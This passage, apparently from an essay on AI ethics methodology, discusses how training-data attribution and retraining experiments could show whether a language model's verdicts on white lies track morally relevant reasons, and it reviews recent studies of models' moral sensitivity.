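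Labels that rewarded a confident or agreeable tone would seem to debunk the verdict, because sounding sure or pleasant has nothing to do with whether a lie is wrong. Tone in training data can affect moral answers. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on sets of 100 short passages about animals, then measured how strongly it preferred conclusions that favored animal welfare. Some passages stated facts with certainty, for example that sensors had "conclusively confirmed" an animal was trapped in a shaft. Others covered the same topics tentatively. Both sets weakened the model's preference for pro-animal conclusions, but the tentative set weakened it much more. This was the largest of the ten effects they measured, though it almost disappeared on the larger Mistral 7B.

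A counterexample is a model that the labels have made more lenient in general but no less sensitive to the friend's loss. Suppose its verdict scores before preference training were −0.60 for the scarf and 1.40 for the business plan, and the labels lowered both by 0.50, to −1.10 and 0.90. The difference is still 2.00, and the model still calls the harmful lie wrong. The labels are a source of the lenient score, but the judgment responds to the friend's loss as much as before.

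Unrelated text supports the weakest inference. It might equally suggest that the verdict is an accident of training or that the attribution method has failed, for example by inflating the scores of short fragments. Text that looks unrelated can also teach the relevant lesson. Kutasov and colleagues found that their most efficient training data was conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, while the assistant faced no dilemma and took no actions. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior as much as a dataset roughly 28 times the size that was modeled on the test scenarios, and they led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behavior. Fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably also helped, although they were not written to be about blackmail.

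### How much a finding is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors one explanation over another. Here the two explanations are that the verdict tracks reasons and that the model copied it. Suppose, for illustration, that the source would be argumentative text 60 percent of the time if the verdict tracks reasons, and 20 percent of the time if the model copied it. Finding argumentative text then has a likelihood ratio of

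$$\frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3.$$

Someone who began with even odds should become 75 percent confident that the verdict tracks reasons.

This assumes that the method always finds the true source. Suppose instead that it does so only half the time, and otherwise returns argumentative text at even odds whatever the truth is. The two probabilities become

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35.$$

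The ratio falls to 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6, so the same person should be only 61 percent confident. Assuming 50 percent accuracy isn't especially pessimistic, because irrelevant sentences often ranked highly in tests with known answers.

The figure of 20 percent may also be too low. People who write a moral verdict often add some argument for it, so even a copied verdict could easily come from text that argues for it. If the figure were 40 percent, the ratio would be 1.5 for a perfect method and about 1.2 for the unreliable one, and a finding that weak would hardly justify the computation.

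Three independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.57, would give stronger evidence, with a combined ratio of about 3.9. But findings for the scarf, the haircut and the burnt dinner would not be independent if they came from the same method, because a method that favors long essays for one query will probably favor them for the others.

Testing the judgment directly is likely to be much more informative than tracing its sources. If a model that tracks reasons would pass a good test 90 percent of the time and a model that copies would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model tracks reasons by 9. Tracing can still help by showing which cases to include in the test. For example, if the essays behind a verdict are all about lost money, the test should include a lie that endangers the friend's health.

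### What existing tests measure

Few researchers have tested moral judgment in this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and three quarters compared them with some reference answer. Only a third tested what Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity, the ability to identify which facts of a case matter. Almost half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justifications gave the actual reasons for the verdicts.

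Snoswell and colleagues think that reference answers are the wrong standard for most moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about such questions. They propose asking whether a model is reasonable, by which they mean that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them adequately, it is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are reasonable. A model could be perfectly consistent just by answering "not wrong" to every question about lying, so a test also needs cases that should get different answers.

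Most test cases also make the task too easy. According to Snoswell and colleagues, nearly all the papers used scenarios in which the morally relevant facts already stood out, which they compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. In an experiment by Kilov and colleagues, described in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant details. The models in that experiment are now old. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that even some smaller models reason well about moral cases when researchers elicit their abilities better, so a single failed test might reflect a poor prompt.

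Other researchers have tested whether irrelevant information changes a model's answer. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked eight models to act as a named person and make a choice, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The models first read about something good, neutral or bad that the person had done in an unrelated situation. Reading about a good deed instead of a bad one changed the probability of the most moral choice by up to 15.4 percentage points.

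Past conduct may be relevant here because it is evidence of what the person would do, even though it has no bearing on what the person should do. A model asked to play a character could sensibly use that evidence. This justification is less convincing for the three models whose choices also shifted when someone else had done the deed.

Morally irrelevant text can affect a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added such text to everyday scenarios and measured how much the probability of each verdict changed. For GPT-4.1 and the verdict "It's wrong", the mean change was about 23 percent with neutral text and 35 percent with negative text. Irrelevant changes will probably affect any model's verdicts to some degree, so a test of whether a model tracks reasons has to compare the effect of a relevant change with the effect of an irrelevant one.

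### An experiment that joins the two questions

A researcher could combine attribution, retraining and a test of sensitivity as follows:

1. Write new cases in pairs that differ in one feature. Some pairs should differ in something relevant, such as how much the friend could lose or whether she asked for an honest opinion. Others should differ only in something irrelevant. UAB Reporter (2026), in an article about the work of Haas and colleagues, gives a helpful example: lying to a spouse is usually acceptable for a surprise party, but it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.
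2. Measure the original model's verdict scores on every case, using several wordings.
3. Run attribution on the verdict about the scarf, and separately on the difference between the scores for the business plan and the scarf. Sort the highest-ranked text into verdict lists, arguments, labels that favor a tone, and unrelated text.
4. Retrain the model without each group of text, several times with different random seeds. As a control, remove random text of the same length and topic. To find out what the arguments contribute beyond their conclusions, also train a version in which each argument is replaced by its conclusion.
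5. Repeat the measurements, and check that the retrained models still understand the cases, for example that the friend would lose her savings.

The invented scores below illustrate four possible results. A positive score again means that the model leans toward "wrong". In every row, the verdicts stay the same when only the weekday changes.

| Text removed | Scarf and business plan before | Scarf and business plan after | What follows |
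|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | −1.10 and 0.90 | −0.70 and −0.50 | Vindicates |
| Labels for an agreeable tone | −1.10 and −1.00 | −0.60 and 1.10 | Debunks |
| Labels for an agreeable tone | −1.10 and 0.90 | −0.60 and 1.40 | Neither |
| Any group | −1.10 and 0.90 | −1.10 and 0.90 | Neither |

A result vindicates the model's verdict if the original model distinguishes the harmless lie from the harmful one, but a model trained without the arguments mostly does not, even though it still understands both cases. In that case, the arguments taught the original model to respond to the friend's loss. If removing a list of bare verdicts had the same effect, that would vindicate the model's verdict just as well, because the list would have taught the model to respond to the right feature.

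In the debunking result, the original model excuses both lies almost equally, while the model retrained without the tone labels distinguishes between them. The labels were therefore preventing the friend's loss from affecting the verdict, which is the evidence a debunker needs. This counts against the original model's verdict on the scarf, even though the retrained model gives the same answer, because the original would have excused the lie however much the friend lost by it.

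When both scores shift equally, the labels have changed how lenient the model is but not what it responds to. Such a shift gives a user no reason to trust the model's answer more or less, except in close cases. If the score for the scarf had gone from slightly below zero to slightly above it, the labels would have decided the answer, and a user would have reason to doubt it. When neither score changes, the flagged text may have been irrelevant, or other text may have taken its place. The original model's scores are still evidence that it tracks reasons, but the tracing adds no further evidence.

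All of these readings depend on the friend's potential loss being morally relevant. Someone who thinks every lie is equally wrong would deny that it is. The experiment also needs several kinds of loss, to detect a model that responds only to money.

No one appears to have run this experiment. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) probably came closest in *Small edits, large models*. They studied 125 edits that a group of volunteers had made to Wikipedia to add information about animal welfare. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the resulting passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then scored every passage's influence with MAGIC, which follows the training run. For questions about companies' and politicians' records on animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies and politicians, only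 four to six of the top ten did, about what chance would give.

Brazilek and colleagues then trained one model on only the volunteers' passages and another on only the unrelated ones. The first had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of 8.4 on animal welfare text, compared with 12.4 for the second. They conclude that the attributions are causal, which is fair for the topic as a whole. But they didn't remove the flagged passages and retrain, and predicting text about animal welfare is different from judging how people should treat animals. Many of the questions were factual, such as what a supermarket's policy is. The study doesn't test whether a verdict changes when a morally relevant feature changes.

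A follow-up by the same lead author shows how misleading perplexity can be. Brazilek and Dunn first used perplexity to compare passages with and without moral vocabulary, and found a strong effect. The effect almost vanished when they rewrote the passages so that both versions used nearly the same words about animals, because the model had learned the vocabulary and not the attitude. They then had the model choose between two answers with matching vocabulary, one favoring animal welfare and one acknowledging the concern but reaching a different conclusion. This test is a much better measure of a moral view, but it rewards the pro-animal answer in every case, so a model could score well by always siding with the animals.

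Brazilek and Dunn also tried MAGIC on pairs of passages that differed in a single feature. The estimated effects shrank toward zero as they added more pairs, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They attribute this to the similarity of the passages, whose gradients differed so little that noise from the order of training hid the difference. Separating essays that argue about white lies from essays that merely excuse them would run into the same problem, since both use much the same words. A researcher trying the combined experiment would probably have to sort the documents by reading them, or have a model do it, and then retrain to find out which group mattered.
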